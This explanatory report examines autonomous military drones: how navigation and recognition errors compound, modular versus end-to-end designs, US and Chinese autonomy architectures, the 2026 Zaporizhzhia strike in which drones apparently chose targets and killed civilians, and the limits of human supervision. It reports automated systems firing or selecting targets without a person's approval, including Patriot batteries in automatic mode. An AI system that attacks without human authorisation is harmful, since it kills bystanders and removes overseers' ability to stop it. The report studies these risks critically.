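On the way, jamming cuts off satellite navigation. The position filter continues with the camera and inertial sensors, but its typical error grows from 3 metres to 20. The planner receives the larger error estimate and widens its safety margins. A gap on the direct route is now too narrow, so the planner chooses a longer route past a village, where matching buildings to a map reduces the error to 10 metres. The mission manager switches from transit to search only when the drone is far enough inside the search area that a 10-metre error doesn't matter.

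The recognition software then reports a vehicle, sending a box in the image, scores of 0.7 for "launcher" and 0.2 for "lorry", and the time of the image. The shared picture places the vehicle on the map by combining the drone's position with the direction of the camera. At 1,000 metres, a typical pointing error of half a degree moves the result sideways by about 9 metres. Independent errors add as squares, so combining this with the drone's 10-metre position error gives a typical error in the vehicle's position of √(10² + 9²), or about 13 metres.

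A minute later the software detects a similar vehicle 30 metres from the first sighting. Each position has a typical error of 13 metres, so both sightings could easily be of the same vehicle. If the software understated the error as 5 metres, it would record two vehicles and show the operator a launcher that does not exist. If it overstated the error, it could merge two real vehicles into one.

A score of 0.7 is too low for a firm report but high enough to justify a closer look, so the mission manager starts an inspection. The planner searches for a viewpoint on another side of the object. The controller reports that a crosswind is pushing the drone off its route, so the planner keeps the route further from the boundary. From the new angle the score rises to 0.9, and the drone sends the operator the images, the time and the map position with its 13-metre error. The operator needs the error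 figure because a farmhouse stands 20 metres from the vehicle, and the coordinates alone could mark either.

Some information about this uncertainty is lost as data passes between components. The mission manager has to choose one behaviour, and its output does not include how uncertain that choice was. If the operator's screen shows only the word "launcher", the operator cannot tell a confidence score of 0.9 from one of 0.99.

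Several aircraft that pool their observations lose information in a similar way. Lv and colleagues distinguish between combining raw data, features extracted from the data, and finished conclusions. Raw data need a fast link, so they suit sensors aboard a single aircraft, while features suit exchanges between aircraft. Conclusions need the least bandwidth, but the receiver cannot check them against the images. If one drone passes on a conclusion, such as a sighting, and another sends it back as its own, the first drone may count the same evidence twice.

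### How errors combine

Suppose navigation succeeds on 95 percent of flights, recognition on 90 percent, and planning and control on 90 percent. If failures are independent, all three succeed on about 77 percent of flights (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90). The system therefore fails on about 23 percent of flights, even though no single part fails on more than 10 percent.

Failures are rarely independent, because a wrong position can cause a recognition error. Software often uses the map to set the starting odds that an object is a target. If one object in five is a target, as might be the case at a military depot, the detector in the earlier example, with a detection rate of 95 percent and a false-alarm rate of 2 percent, is right in 92 percent of its reports. At a market where one object in 1,000 is a target, it is right in only about 5 percent. If the drone is over the market but its position estimate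 puts it over the depot, the software will give a report a 92 percent chance of being right when the real chance is about 5 percent, even though the detector is working as well as before.

Smoke can impair navigation and recognition at the same time, because both may depend on the same camera. In the table, smoke is assumed to cover the area on one flight in ten. The figures are invented, but they give the same overall rates for the three functions as before.

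| | Clear air | Smoke | All flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation succeeds | 99% | 59% | 95% |
| Recognition succeeds | 96% | 36% | 90% |
| Planning and control succeed | 95% | 45% | 90% |
| All three succeed | 90% | 10% | 82% |

The overall success rate is 82 percent, higher than the 77 percent for independent failures, because the failures now occur on the same flights. But the system works nine times in ten in clear air and one time in ten in smoke, so a commander who knew only the average would expect far too much of it on a smoky day.

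Navigation and recognition also fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. In the table, both fail on 2.7 percent of flights, whereas independent failures would coincide on 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5 percent. Designers often rely on one function to reveal a mistake in another. For example, if the map shows a depot below and the camera shows a market, the position estimate may well be wrong. In smoke, the software may have neither a reliable position nor a usable image, so it may be unable to make this comparison.

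The three success rates limit the system's overall success rate, even if nobody knows how the failures are related. If no two failures occur on the same flight, 5 + 10 + 10 = 25 percent of flights fail. If the failures overlap as much as possible, 10 percent fail. The system therefore succeeds on between 75 and 90 percent of flights, provided the three rates hold in actual mission conditions.

The general formula needs no assumption of independence:

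P(all succeed) = P(N) × P(R | N) × P(C | N, R)

N, R and C stand for success in navigation, recognition, and planning and control, and the vertical bar means "given that". Multiplying the three rates gives the correct overall success rate if engineers measured recognition only on flights that reached the right place, and planning and control only after both earlier steps succeeded. A recognition rate from a separate test on clear images should not be used in this formula, because the test leaves out conditions that affect both navigation and recognition.

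The formula also counts a vehicle that detects it is lost and flies home as the same kind of failure as one that attacks the wrong object. Designers can make the mission manager turn the vehicle back whenever the position error or the recognition score is doubtful. This prevents some wrong attacks but also ends some flights that would have succeeded. It does not help when the software reports a wrong result with high confidence.

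### Modular and end-to-end designs

A modular system has separate parts that exchange defined messages. In an end-to-end design, developers train one neural network to turn sensor data directly into a path or steering commands. Some designs lie in between and use several networks that developers train together.

*Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild* (2021), a paper from the University of Zurich, provides good evidence for end-to-end flight. Antonio Loquercio, Elia Kaufmann and colleagues argued that separate stages for sensing, mapping and planning add delay and let errors build up. They trained a network entirely in simulation to imitate a planner with full knowledge of its surroundings. The network turned noisy camera data into short flight paths and steered a real drone at high speed through forests and collapsed buildings that were not in its training. It outperformed conventional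 obstacle-avoidance systems. However, a conventional controller still followed the paths, and the drone only had to avoid obstacles while flying in a given direction, so the experiment did not test how well such a network would choose targets.

A modular system is easier to investigate after an accident. If a vehicle flies into the wrong street, engineers can go through the recorded messages and find the first wrong one, such as a position that was off by 200 metres. But the recognition module is usually a neural network itself, so the record may show that it labelled a tractor as a tank but not why. The system may also fail even though every module meets its specification, for example if the planner assumes a smaller position error than the navigation filter reports.

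With a single network, there may be no intermediate message to check, and the network can produce good results in training for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes how this can happen. A network learns to drive from recordings in which a dashboard light comes on whenever the human driver brakes. It may learn to brake when the light is on instead of when someone steps into the road. Its actions then match the recordings almost perfectly, but it drives badly on its own. A network trained to imitate past attacks could similarly learn to rely on a side effect of the attacks. Lv and colleagues want more interpretable methods for the perception that crewed and unmanned aircraft share, because combat requires high reliability.

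The design also affects human control. A modular weapon's software identifies an object before it starts an attack, and it can wait for a person between the two steps. A network that turns images directly into steering commands has no such pause unless its designers add one. The case for using learned software within a modular design is therefore stronger for a combat system. The performance evidence concerns flying around obstacles, where delay matters most, but the need to trace a decision is greatest when selecting a target.

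### Separating the software from the aircraft

Modular design also lets an armed force buy the software and the vehicle from different companies. The US Air Force is doing this with its collaborative combat aircraft, the uncrewed jets that accompany fighters. According to Hindustan Times, the Air Force ordered two competing designs, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, into production on 17 June 2026. It wants more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade at about $30 million each, roughly a third of the price of an F-35.

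The Pentagon uses the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture to separate the autonomy software from the aircraft, and holds a parallel competition for the software. A reference architecture sets out which parts a system has and how they connect, and leaves the contents of each part to its supplier. With this kind of split, the aircraft's manufacturer normally remains responsible for the flight controller, which prevents stalls and keeps the aircraft within its structural limits. The autonomy software sends the flight controller a requested heading, speed or manoeuvre rather than moving the control surfaces itself.

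Two flights in February 2026 tested the separation of software from aircraft. Collins Aerospace's Sidekick software flew on the YFQ-42A early in the month, and Shield AI's Hivemind flew on the YFQ-44A later that month. The YFQ-44A has also switched between Hivemind and Anduril's own software, Lattice, in mid-flight. Hindustan Times concludes that the Air Force can load new tactics as software updates without changing the aircraft.

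The switch is good evidence that two companies' programs can command the same jet, but it is harder to judge as a test of combat use. A program that takes over during a mission needs data on the aircraft's fuel, its boundaries, the objects it has detected and which of them a person has approved as targets. Hindustan Times doesn't report how much of this data Lattice or Hivemind received from the other, what the jet was doing at the time or how long the change took. Without the earlier program's data, the new one would have to find and identify everything again, but using that data would also carry over any mistakes in it.

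A common interface has to define what messages mean as well as their format. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 after one program supplied thrust data in pound-force seconds and another read them as newton-seconds. Recognition scores could cause a less visible mismatch. When one company's detector gives a score of 0.9, it may be right nine times in ten, while another's may be right only six times in ten. A mission manager with a fixed score threshold would then behave differently if the detector were replaced, even though every message had the correct format.

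Separating the autonomy software from the aircraft also increases the number of combinations that need testing. Two aircraft and three autonomy programs make six pairs, and an update to one program affects two of them. The Air Force received its first two aircraft at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada by late September and describes them as semi-autonomous. It is using them for experiments with crewed jets, and an F-22 pilot has directed a YFQ-44A in flight.

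### A Chinese standard for groups of vehicles

*Collaborative awareness, decision-making, and control for unmanned systems* (T/CICC 02002-2025) sets out a similar architecture for groups of vehicles. The Chinese Institute of Command and Control (CICC), a professional association, issued it as a voluntary group standard, not a government regulation. It took effect on 29 September 2025. Southeast University, the Beijing Institute of Technology and other universities wrote much of it, together with several companies.

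The standard covers aircraft, ground vehicles and boats, along with the command centre and the network that connect them. It divides the work into six layers: situational awareness, decision, planning, motion control, evaluation and testing. The awareness layer detects and tracks objects, assesses threats and predicts an opponent's intentions. The decision layer breaks a mission into tasks, ranks targets and assigns vehicles. The planning layer first finds a path free of obstacles and then adds timing, so that two vehicles do not reach the same place at once. It must plan again if a connection drops, the target changes or a vehicle strays too far from its route. The evaluation layer measures how well the first four layers perform and can trigger a new plan during the mission.

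The awareness layer has to check whether the vehicles' pictures of the situation match one another and whether they match the real situation. Software can easily compare two pictures, but a match is weak evidence that they are right, because vehicles can share an error, as when five drones use the same outdated map.

The standard requires vehicles to cope with sensor noise and position errors, but it does not require each layer to pass its uncertainty to the next. It lists measures such as detection rate, time to replan and average tracking error, but sets no minimum value for any of them. It also defines no message formats or running rates, so two companies could both follow it and produce software that cannot exchange messages. The American architecture has the narrower purpose of letting different suppliers' software run on the same aircraft, and the Air Force can make compliance a condition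 of purchase.

The standard also requires systems to improve their own rules automatically from the records of past missions, which makes the systems harder to trace. After a few missions, the rules in use may differ from those engineers tested, so an investigator would need a copy of the exact version that was running.

The standard places people mainly at a terminal, where they watch the vehicles, give commands, receive warnings and can intervene. No layer includes a step for a person to approve an attack. The document refers to the enemy and the battlefield but does not mention weapons, so it is not evidence of how Chinese forces authorise the use of force. According to Outlook India, China's defence ministry said in March 2026 that such weapons must remain under human control, but the standard contains no function that ensures this.

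### The Zaporizhzhia strike of 6 July 2026

The Russian attack on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia is the best-documented case in which software apparently handled navigation, recognition and planning without a person watching. The attack used about six Molniya drones, which are small fixed-wing aircraft. One hit an apartment building and killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Ukraine's state news agency, Ukrinform, at first reported two dead and nine injured, according to Outlook India.

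Ukrainian specialists had seen signs of such weapons before. Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio expert who advises the Ukrainian government, described a Molniya that carried a camera and a computer but no control antenna, according to the Romanian outlet Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*. He had previously seen this arrangement only in the V2U, another Russian attack drone. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites Ukrainian analysis that the V2U lacks the parts an operator would need to control it, and reports that it has selected targets independently. Beskrestnov said Russia used V2U drones against petrol stations in Kharkiv in May, according to Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026). On 3 July, three days before the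 deaths, Levytska (2026) reported his warning that the autonomous Molniya was now in mass use around Zaporizhzhia, in *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia*.

The New York Times published an investigation of the attack on 24 August. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by a Russian news site in exile, describes how Ukrainian experts think the drones worked. People programmed them to fly to a particular place, such as the petrol station. Each drone stayed on course by comparing its camera view with stored images of the terrain. Near the station, its software chose an object to attack, probably a propane tank.

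The physical evidence for the hardware in this account is strong. Some of the drones did not explode and stayed largely intact. Ukrainian officials showed the Times reporters the wreckage of two, and the reporters photographed an Nvidia minicomputer inside each. Nvidia confirmed what the modules were, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator, and air-defence officials detected no radio signals from the group.

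The evidence about the software comes from Ukrainian officials, who said experts had found the terrain images and the code for the types of target on the unencrypted computer. Ukraine is at war with Russia and has an interest in the story, and Russia has not publicly confirmed that it uses autonomous targeting. But the officials' account fits the hardware the reporters saw.

A missing antenna rules out radio control, but it does not prove that software chose the target, because a drone that flies to fixed coordinates needs no antenna either. The attack in waves, which the experts also cite, is even weaker evidence, since an army can launch ordinary drones in waves. The code for target types is stronger evidence, because a drone with fixed coordinates would have no use for it. That code shows a capability, but it does not prove that the software used it on this flight.

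Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article. Tom's Hardware describes readable modules both from the attack and from intact test drones. The claim that the fatal drone had the same equipment and software is therefore partly an inference from other drones. The inference is reasonable because the drones flew as a group and none of them transmitted.

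| Step | What probably happened | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of area | People sent the drones to the petrol station | Ukrainian reconstruction | As planned |
| Navigation | Software compared the ground with stored images | Images on a recovered computer, arrival near the station | Worked |
| Recognition and selection | Software chose propane tanks | Target types in the code | Unknown |
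| Final approach | The drone hit an apartment building | The crash site | Failed |
| Abort | Nobody could stop the attack | No antenna, no radio signals | Not available |

The failure came on the final approach, so the most likely faults are in planning or control. The Insider reports that the drone failed to manoeuvre around a building near the station, and Tom's Hardware that it failed to clear an apartment building. Neither explains why. The drone may have had no software for avoiding obstacles, or it may have detected the building too late to turn. A gust of wind or damage from air defences could also have caused the collision. So could a recognition error, if the software mistook something on the wall for a tank. A record of the flight could show which of these happened, but the published findings mention only images and code.

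Investigators learned as much as they did partly because the terrain images and the target types were separate, readable and unencrypted. If the system had used a single end-to-end network, they would have found millions of numbers and no list of targets.

Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the Times that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone killing civilians with fully autonomous targeting. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) makes a broader claim, that experts believe these are the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop. Ukrainian quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024, according to Tom's Hardware. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, said that Ukraine had also tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea.

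Zaporizhzhia now has about 240 miles of anti-drone netting, and people have put plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. If the sheeting works, a drone that reaches a petrol station will not recognise a target there. Its mission manager might then continue the search, choose another object or crash the drone on the spot. The reports on the strike do not describe how the Russian software handles this case.

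## Supervising from on the loop

No supervisor could have called off the drones at Zaporizhzhia, because they had no radio link. If the link works, whether a supervisor can halt an attack in time depends on how fast the machine attacks, how many machines need attention and how closely the supervisor has been following them.

### The intervention window

To stop a mistaken attack, a supervisor has to notice that a machine is about to attack, understand what target it has selected and what else is nearby, decide whether the attack should go ahead, and send the command to stop. The supervisor has to complete all four steps within the intervention window.

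A drone flying at 25 metres per second will reach a target 500 metres away in 20 seconds. If it alerts its supervisor as soon as it selects the target and can break off until the last moment, the intervention window is the full 20 seconds.

The supervisor can't use all of this time. If the image takes a second to arrive and the command takes a second to travel back, the link delay uses up two seconds. If the drone also needs the last 50 metres to turn away, the supervisor loses another two seconds, which leaves 16. At 50 metres per second, the same drone would reach the target in 10 seconds, and the supervisor would have only 7. Doubling the speed cuts the usable time by more than half because the link delay stays the same.

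A supervisor who is already watching the right drone might need 3 seconds to notice the warning, 8 to understand the scene, 3 to decide and 1 to press the button, a total of 15 seconds that just fits in the time available. Understanding the scene is the hardest step to shorten because an overhead image of a truck does not show whose it is, and the supervisor may have to check a map or an earlier image.

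### How many vehicles one person can handle

Robotics researchers call the number of vehicles that one person can handle the fan-out. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed the measure in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003). It depends on the neglect time (NT), which is how long a vehicle can work acceptably without attention, and the interaction time (IT), which is how long the person needs to deal with it. The usual formula is

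fan-out = NT / IT + 1

While one vehicle works unattended for its neglect time (NT), the person has time to deal with NT / IT others, where IT is the interaction time each vehicle needs. Counting the unattended vehicle as well, the fan-out, or number of vehicles one person can supervise, is NT / IT + 1. If each vehicle can go four minutes without attention and then needs 15 seconds, the fan-out is 240/15 + 1 = 17.

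This assumes that the vehicles need attention neatly one after another. In practice two or three may need it at once, and all but one have to wait. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell, in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), corrected for this by adding the waiting time (WT):

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

The waiting time grows with the number of vehicles, so the formula has to be checked for each number. With 8 vehicles that need attention at random moments, the average wait is about 15 seconds and the formula gives a maximum of 9. With 9 vehicles, the wait is about 19 seconds and the maximum falls to 8. The limit is therefore 8 vehicles, about half the uncorrected figure.

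Cummings and Mitchell also counted the time a vehicle waits because the supervisor has not noticed it needs help. In their simulations, all waiting combined reduced the predicted number of vehicles one person could supervise by up to 67 percent, mainly because of this loss of awareness. Loss of awareness alone reduced the number by 36 percent even with highly automated vehicles that needed a person only in exceptional cases. More automation shortens the queue of vehicles waiting for help, but it does not help the supervisor notice problems sooner.

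Fan-out measures how many robots a person can keep usefully at work, but not whether that person can check every attack before it happens. Determining that requires examining the queue more closely.

### A queue of attacks

Suppose one person watches 12 vehicles, each of which proposes a target every four minutes on average. A new proposal then arrives every 20 seconds on average. If each review takes 15 seconds, the person is busy 75 percent of the time, which seems to leave some slack.

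But cases do not arrive evenly. If they arrive at random, and the review times follow an exponential distribution (many short ones and a few very long ones), the average wait before a review begins is

wait = review time × busy share / (1 − busy share) = 15 × 0.75 / 0.25 = 45 seconds

The review adds 15 seconds, so an average case takes a minute from start to finish. The table shows how this changes with the number of vehicles. The last column gives the share of reviews the person finishes within the 16 usable seconds.

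| Vehicles | Share of time busy | Average wait | Reviews finished in 16 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 1 second | 63% |
| 4 | 25% | 5 seconds | 55% |
| 8 | 50% | 15 seconds | 41% |
| 12 | 75% | 45 seconds | 23% |
| 15 | 94% | 225 seconds | 6% |

With 16 vehicles, cases arrive as fast as the person can review them, and the queue grows without limit. The simple fan-out formula allows 17 vehicles, which would be too many.

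The supervisor does the same work at the same speed whether in the loop or on the loop. When the supervisor is in the loop, each attack waits about a minute in a queue for approval. Some targets drive away in that time, but no attack goes ahead without a review. When the supervisor is on the loop, each drone strikes 20 seconds after selecting its target, even if the review hasn't started or finished. With 12 vehicles, 77 percent of the attacks happen before the supervisor has finished reviewing them.

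In the earlier recognition example, 26 of every 100 reports were wrong at the high threshold. A supervisor with 12 such vehicles who never misjudged an image would still stop only 6 of the 26 mistaken attacks. If each attack needed an operator's approval, an operator with the same perfect judgement would stop all 26.

These results depend little on the assumption about review times. If every review took exactly 15 seconds, the average wait would fall to 22.5 seconds, but the supervisor would still finish only 26 percent of reviews in time, because a review would have to start within one second to meet the 16-second limit. The assumption of random arrivals is probably too favourable, since several drones that find the same column of vehicles will send their cases for review at about the same time.

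### Watching a machine that is usually right

The queue calculation is based on a supervisor who is always equally alert. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this is unrealistic. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then ask a person to watch the automation and take over when it fails. That person gets less practice as the automation improves.

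Bainbridge cited earlier vigilance research suggesting that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer that moved in regular steps and occasionally made a double step. They missed more double steps after the first half hour. A supervisor whose drones select the wrong target once in a long shift has a similar task.

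Bainbridge also pointed out that if a computer makes a decision because it can weigh more information faster than a person, the person can't check that decision as it happens and can at best judge whether the result looks acceptable. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, and her paper is an argument drawn from other people's research, not an experiment.

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of this argument in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Volunteers solved car navigation problems with an expert system, a program that recommends a decision. The level of automation ranged from none to full, and one version in between acted unless the volunteer objected. The expert system then failed, and the volunteers had to continue alone.

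After the automation failed, volunteers who had worked with full automation took longer to decide than those who had worked without any. They perceived the information about as well but understood less of what it meant. These effects were smaller at intermediate levels of automation. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the main cause was the change from actively solving the problem to passively watching a solution.

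A supervisor may therefore see the box around a truck and still be slow to realise that the truck is in a hospital car park. The experiment probably understates the difficulty in one respect, because the volunteers knew that the expert system had failed, whereas a drone displays the same kind of box whether it has selected the right truck or the wrong one. But the volunteers were not trained crews, and choosing a driving route is very different from judging an attack.

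### Trust in the machine's answer

A fully attentive person may still accept a wrong answer because a machine gave it, a tendency called automation bias. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the wings and tail whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

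People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate was 20 percent for people with the least experience and knowledge of AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 percent for those with the most. Moderate familiarity with AI therefore went with the most reliance on it. The differences are modest, though, and the 16 percent figure is based on few people, since only 25 of the roughly 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly. Changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, because the advice was often right.

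Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the AI's advice against a guide, the cadets followed the advice an estimated 8 percent of the time when it was wrong, and the public 18 percent. The difference remained after the team allowed for the cadets' better scores in practice rounds and greater knowledge of AI.

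Military training may explain this, but the experiment cannot show that it does. The cadets took part in 2025 and the public in 2022, and fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey. Cadets are also not experienced crews under fire.

Kahn and colleagues found the opposite mistake more common, reporting that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds. This figure is probably too high, because the analysis appears to include rounds in which people were already right and had no reason to change their answer. The 702 members of the public did five easy rounds each, about four in nine of them with AI advice. That makes about 1,560 rounds with advice, and the analysis covers 1,592.

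People relied on bad advice much more in a simulation of drone warfare. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 participants saw rapid series of eight images, each marked as containing enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its mark. Participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemies or allies, hear a robot's opinion and decide whether to fire a missile. The robot described itself as fallible, and it disagreed with them at random in half of the trials.

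When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58 percent of the time. Their accuracy in those trials fell from 72 to 54 percent, little better than chance. They were more likely to change their answer when they had been unsure at first and when they thought the robot was intelligent. A second experiment with virtual robots also produced reversals in most cases.

The 23 percent in the nine-country survey includes rounds where the advice agreed with the person, so it is not directly comparable with the 58 percent. Random advice contradicts a yes-or-no answer half of the time, so the survey figure corresponds to at most about 46 percent of the rounds with a disagreement. Holbrook and colleagues also gave participants nothing to check against except their memory of an image shown for 0.65 seconds, so participants could reasonably assume that the robot had seen it better.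 The result applies best to a supervisor who has to judge an attack from a label and a blurred picture.

People may not notice how much a machine influences them. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical decisions in the military, participants who received a robot's advice often doubted its moral understanding, and none reported following it blindly. But they were describing their own reasoning, whereas Holbrook and his colleagues measured what people did.

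Better software may make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A supervisor who has seen a drone choose correctly 500 times has good reason to expect the next choice to be correct, and so less reason to check it closely.

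In all three experiments on following advice, people made a decision in every round, as they do in a system with a human in the loop. A supervisor on the loop can also mistakenly do nothing because no alarm sounded. Kahn and her colleagues acknowledge that their design could not measure such omissions. Their results are therefore better evidence about approving attacks than about stopping them.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

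During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. Patriot is an air-defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and can fire on its crew's order or automatically. On 23 March, a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing the pilot.

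The British Ministry of Defence reported on the first case in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). Patriot's software classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The board of inquiry found the criteria for this classification much too broad for the missiles Iraq was thought to have. The Tornado did not answer the radio query that identifies friendly aircraft, probably because its equipment had lost power. The battery also lacked some of its communications equipment, so its crew had a poor picture of other air traffic in the area.

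The crew had about a minute to decide and chose to fire. According to the inquiry, their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. A minute is three times as long as the window in the drone example, but the crew had little independent information on which to base their decision.

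Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes the confusion about who had to act in the F/A-18 case. Patriot radars showed what looked like a ballistic missile, and a headquarters ordered a battery to bring its launchers to readiness. The people involved believed the decision to fire was still to come, but the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired without an order once the launchers were ready.

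In 2005, the Defense Science Board's task force on Patriot blamed poor identification of friendly aircraft, poor information sharing between units, and a largely automatic way of operating in which crews learned to trust the software. Automatic operation was designed for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by about 4,000 to one. At that ratio, mistaking one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile would produce four false alarms for each real missile. The task force recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

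Horowitz and Kahn describe the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, which an organisational habit of defaulting to automatic settings made easier. The inquiries do not support blaming the crews alone, because the army had chosen the settings and the training before either battery fired.

### Claims of one person directing many machines

On 20 January 2026 the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV reported that one soldier could control more than 200 drones in a test by the National University of Defense Technology, many more than the calculations above allow, according to Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026) in *PLA Watch 14*, a newsletter of the Asia Society's China centre. Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026), which relies on the South China Morning Post's account of the broadcast, adds that the drones were fixed-wing aircraft launched from several vehicles. They divided the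 work among themselves, and each could switch between reconnaissance, distraction and attack.

If each of the 200 drones raised a case every four minutes, a new one would arrive every 1.2 seconds. At 15 seconds per review, at least 13 people would have to work without a break to keep up. For one person to be busy no more than 75 percent of the time, each drone could raise a case only about once every 67 minutes.

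The claim can still be true if "control" means giving the whole swarm a task. A person can order 200 drones to search a valley as easily as 20, but cannot judge 200 separate attacks as they happen. The accounts of the broadcast do not include the number of attacks the soldier approved or could have stopped. The footage showed several researchers monitoring the drones on a screen. No independent observer has published results from the test.

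The state-owned China Electronics Technology Group makes a similar claim for 96 drones, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China’s Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026). SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft* attributes this capacity to a command vehicle that serves two launchers of 48 drones each, and reports that CCTV compared it to one person flying 100 kites on a single string. The comparison leaves out target selection, which is the difficult part. The company's engineers also said that the drones could complete the mission together without a signal. The person at the command vehicle could not stop any of them without one.

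The American example involves far fewer machines. In October 2026 an F-22 fighter pilot gave high-level instructions to a YFQ-44A, one of the US Air Force's uncrewed collaborative combat aircraft, whose software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*). An F-22 pilot had directed another drone in a similar test in February, according to SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots*.

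The October flight involved a single YFQ-44A, and the Air Force did not disclose the manoeuvres, combat tasks or software, according to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*. The test shows that a pilot can pass instructions to one uncrewed jet in flight, but it is not evidence that a pilot can supervise several. The published accounts include no measure of the pilot's workload.

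That workload matters because the pilot also has to fly and fight. A pilot who can spare only a quarter of their time for the uncrewed jets would need a minute to complete a 15-second review. With four minutes of neglect time, the simple fan-out formula would then give 5 vehicles per pilot instead of 17, before any correction for waiting. The number of vehicles per pilot will become important if the programme grows as planned, to 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032.

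The Air Force intends to keep a person in the loop for weapons. After a YFQ-44A fired a missile at a digital target in July, the US Air Force stated in *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* that the decision to release any weapon remains exclusively with a human operator. In the same statement, General Dale White said that the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". These claims are consistent if a pilot approves each shot and the software then performs the steps, but not if the pilot sets only the parameters and the software chooses when to shoot and at what. A published description of what the pilot approves would show which arrangement applies.

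### Giving the supervisor a real chance to intervene

The most direct remedy is to give each supervisor fewer vehicles. In the queue example, reducing the number from 12 to 4 raises the share of timely reviews from 23 to 55 percent. It also triples the number of supervisors needed, which removes much of the staff savings that led armies to put people on the loop.

Slowing the attack helps more: if each drone circles for an extra minute before it attacks, the usable time grows from 16 to 76 seconds. A supervisor with 12 vehicles then finishes 72 percent of reviews in time, and one with 4 vehicles finishes 98 percent. The extra minute exposes the drone to enemy fire, and a truck moving at 60 kilometres an hour travels a kilometre in that time. An interceptor that has to hit an incoming missile cannot circle.

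A better interface can save the supervisor time without changing the attack. If the screen removes each case as soon as its window closes, the supervisor doesn't spend time on attacks that have already happened. With 12 vehicles and 16 usable seconds, this raises the share of timely reviews from 23 to 55 percent, the same improvement as removing eight vehicles. The system should still record the removed cases, because each one is an attack that went ahead without a completed review.

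Alerts can direct supervisors' attention to the most urgent or doubtful cases, such as an attack near a school. They help supervisors notice an attack sooner but do little to help them understand it. They can also do harm if most are false, because people learn to ignore them, or if they are too selective, because people stop looking at anything that has not triggered one.

To counter automation bias, the interface has to make people examine the evidence. Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that the most effective designs prompt users to verify the machine's output independently, while simplistic or overly demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. A screen could show the image before the label and ask the supervisor what it contains. This takes time, so it is better suited to a drone that can wait than to one 16 seconds from its target.

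To keep screeners alert, airport X-ray machines occasionally insert a false image of a weapon into the picture of a real bag, and the software records whether the screener notices it. This method may also be useful for supervisors of unmanned combat systems. An army could insert known mistakes into the cases it shows them in training and measure how many they catch at the end of a shift.

Of the remedies, a pause for approval changes the outcome most, because it puts the person back in the loop. An army can limit the pause to attacks on trucks, buildings and people, and let the machine act at once against missiles. A similar proposal in The Cipher Brief would reserve human approval for slow decisions with high stakes. It would also have armed forces state, for each type of mission, where people stand in relation to the loop, why, and what trade-offs this involves among speed, survivability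 and risk of escalation.

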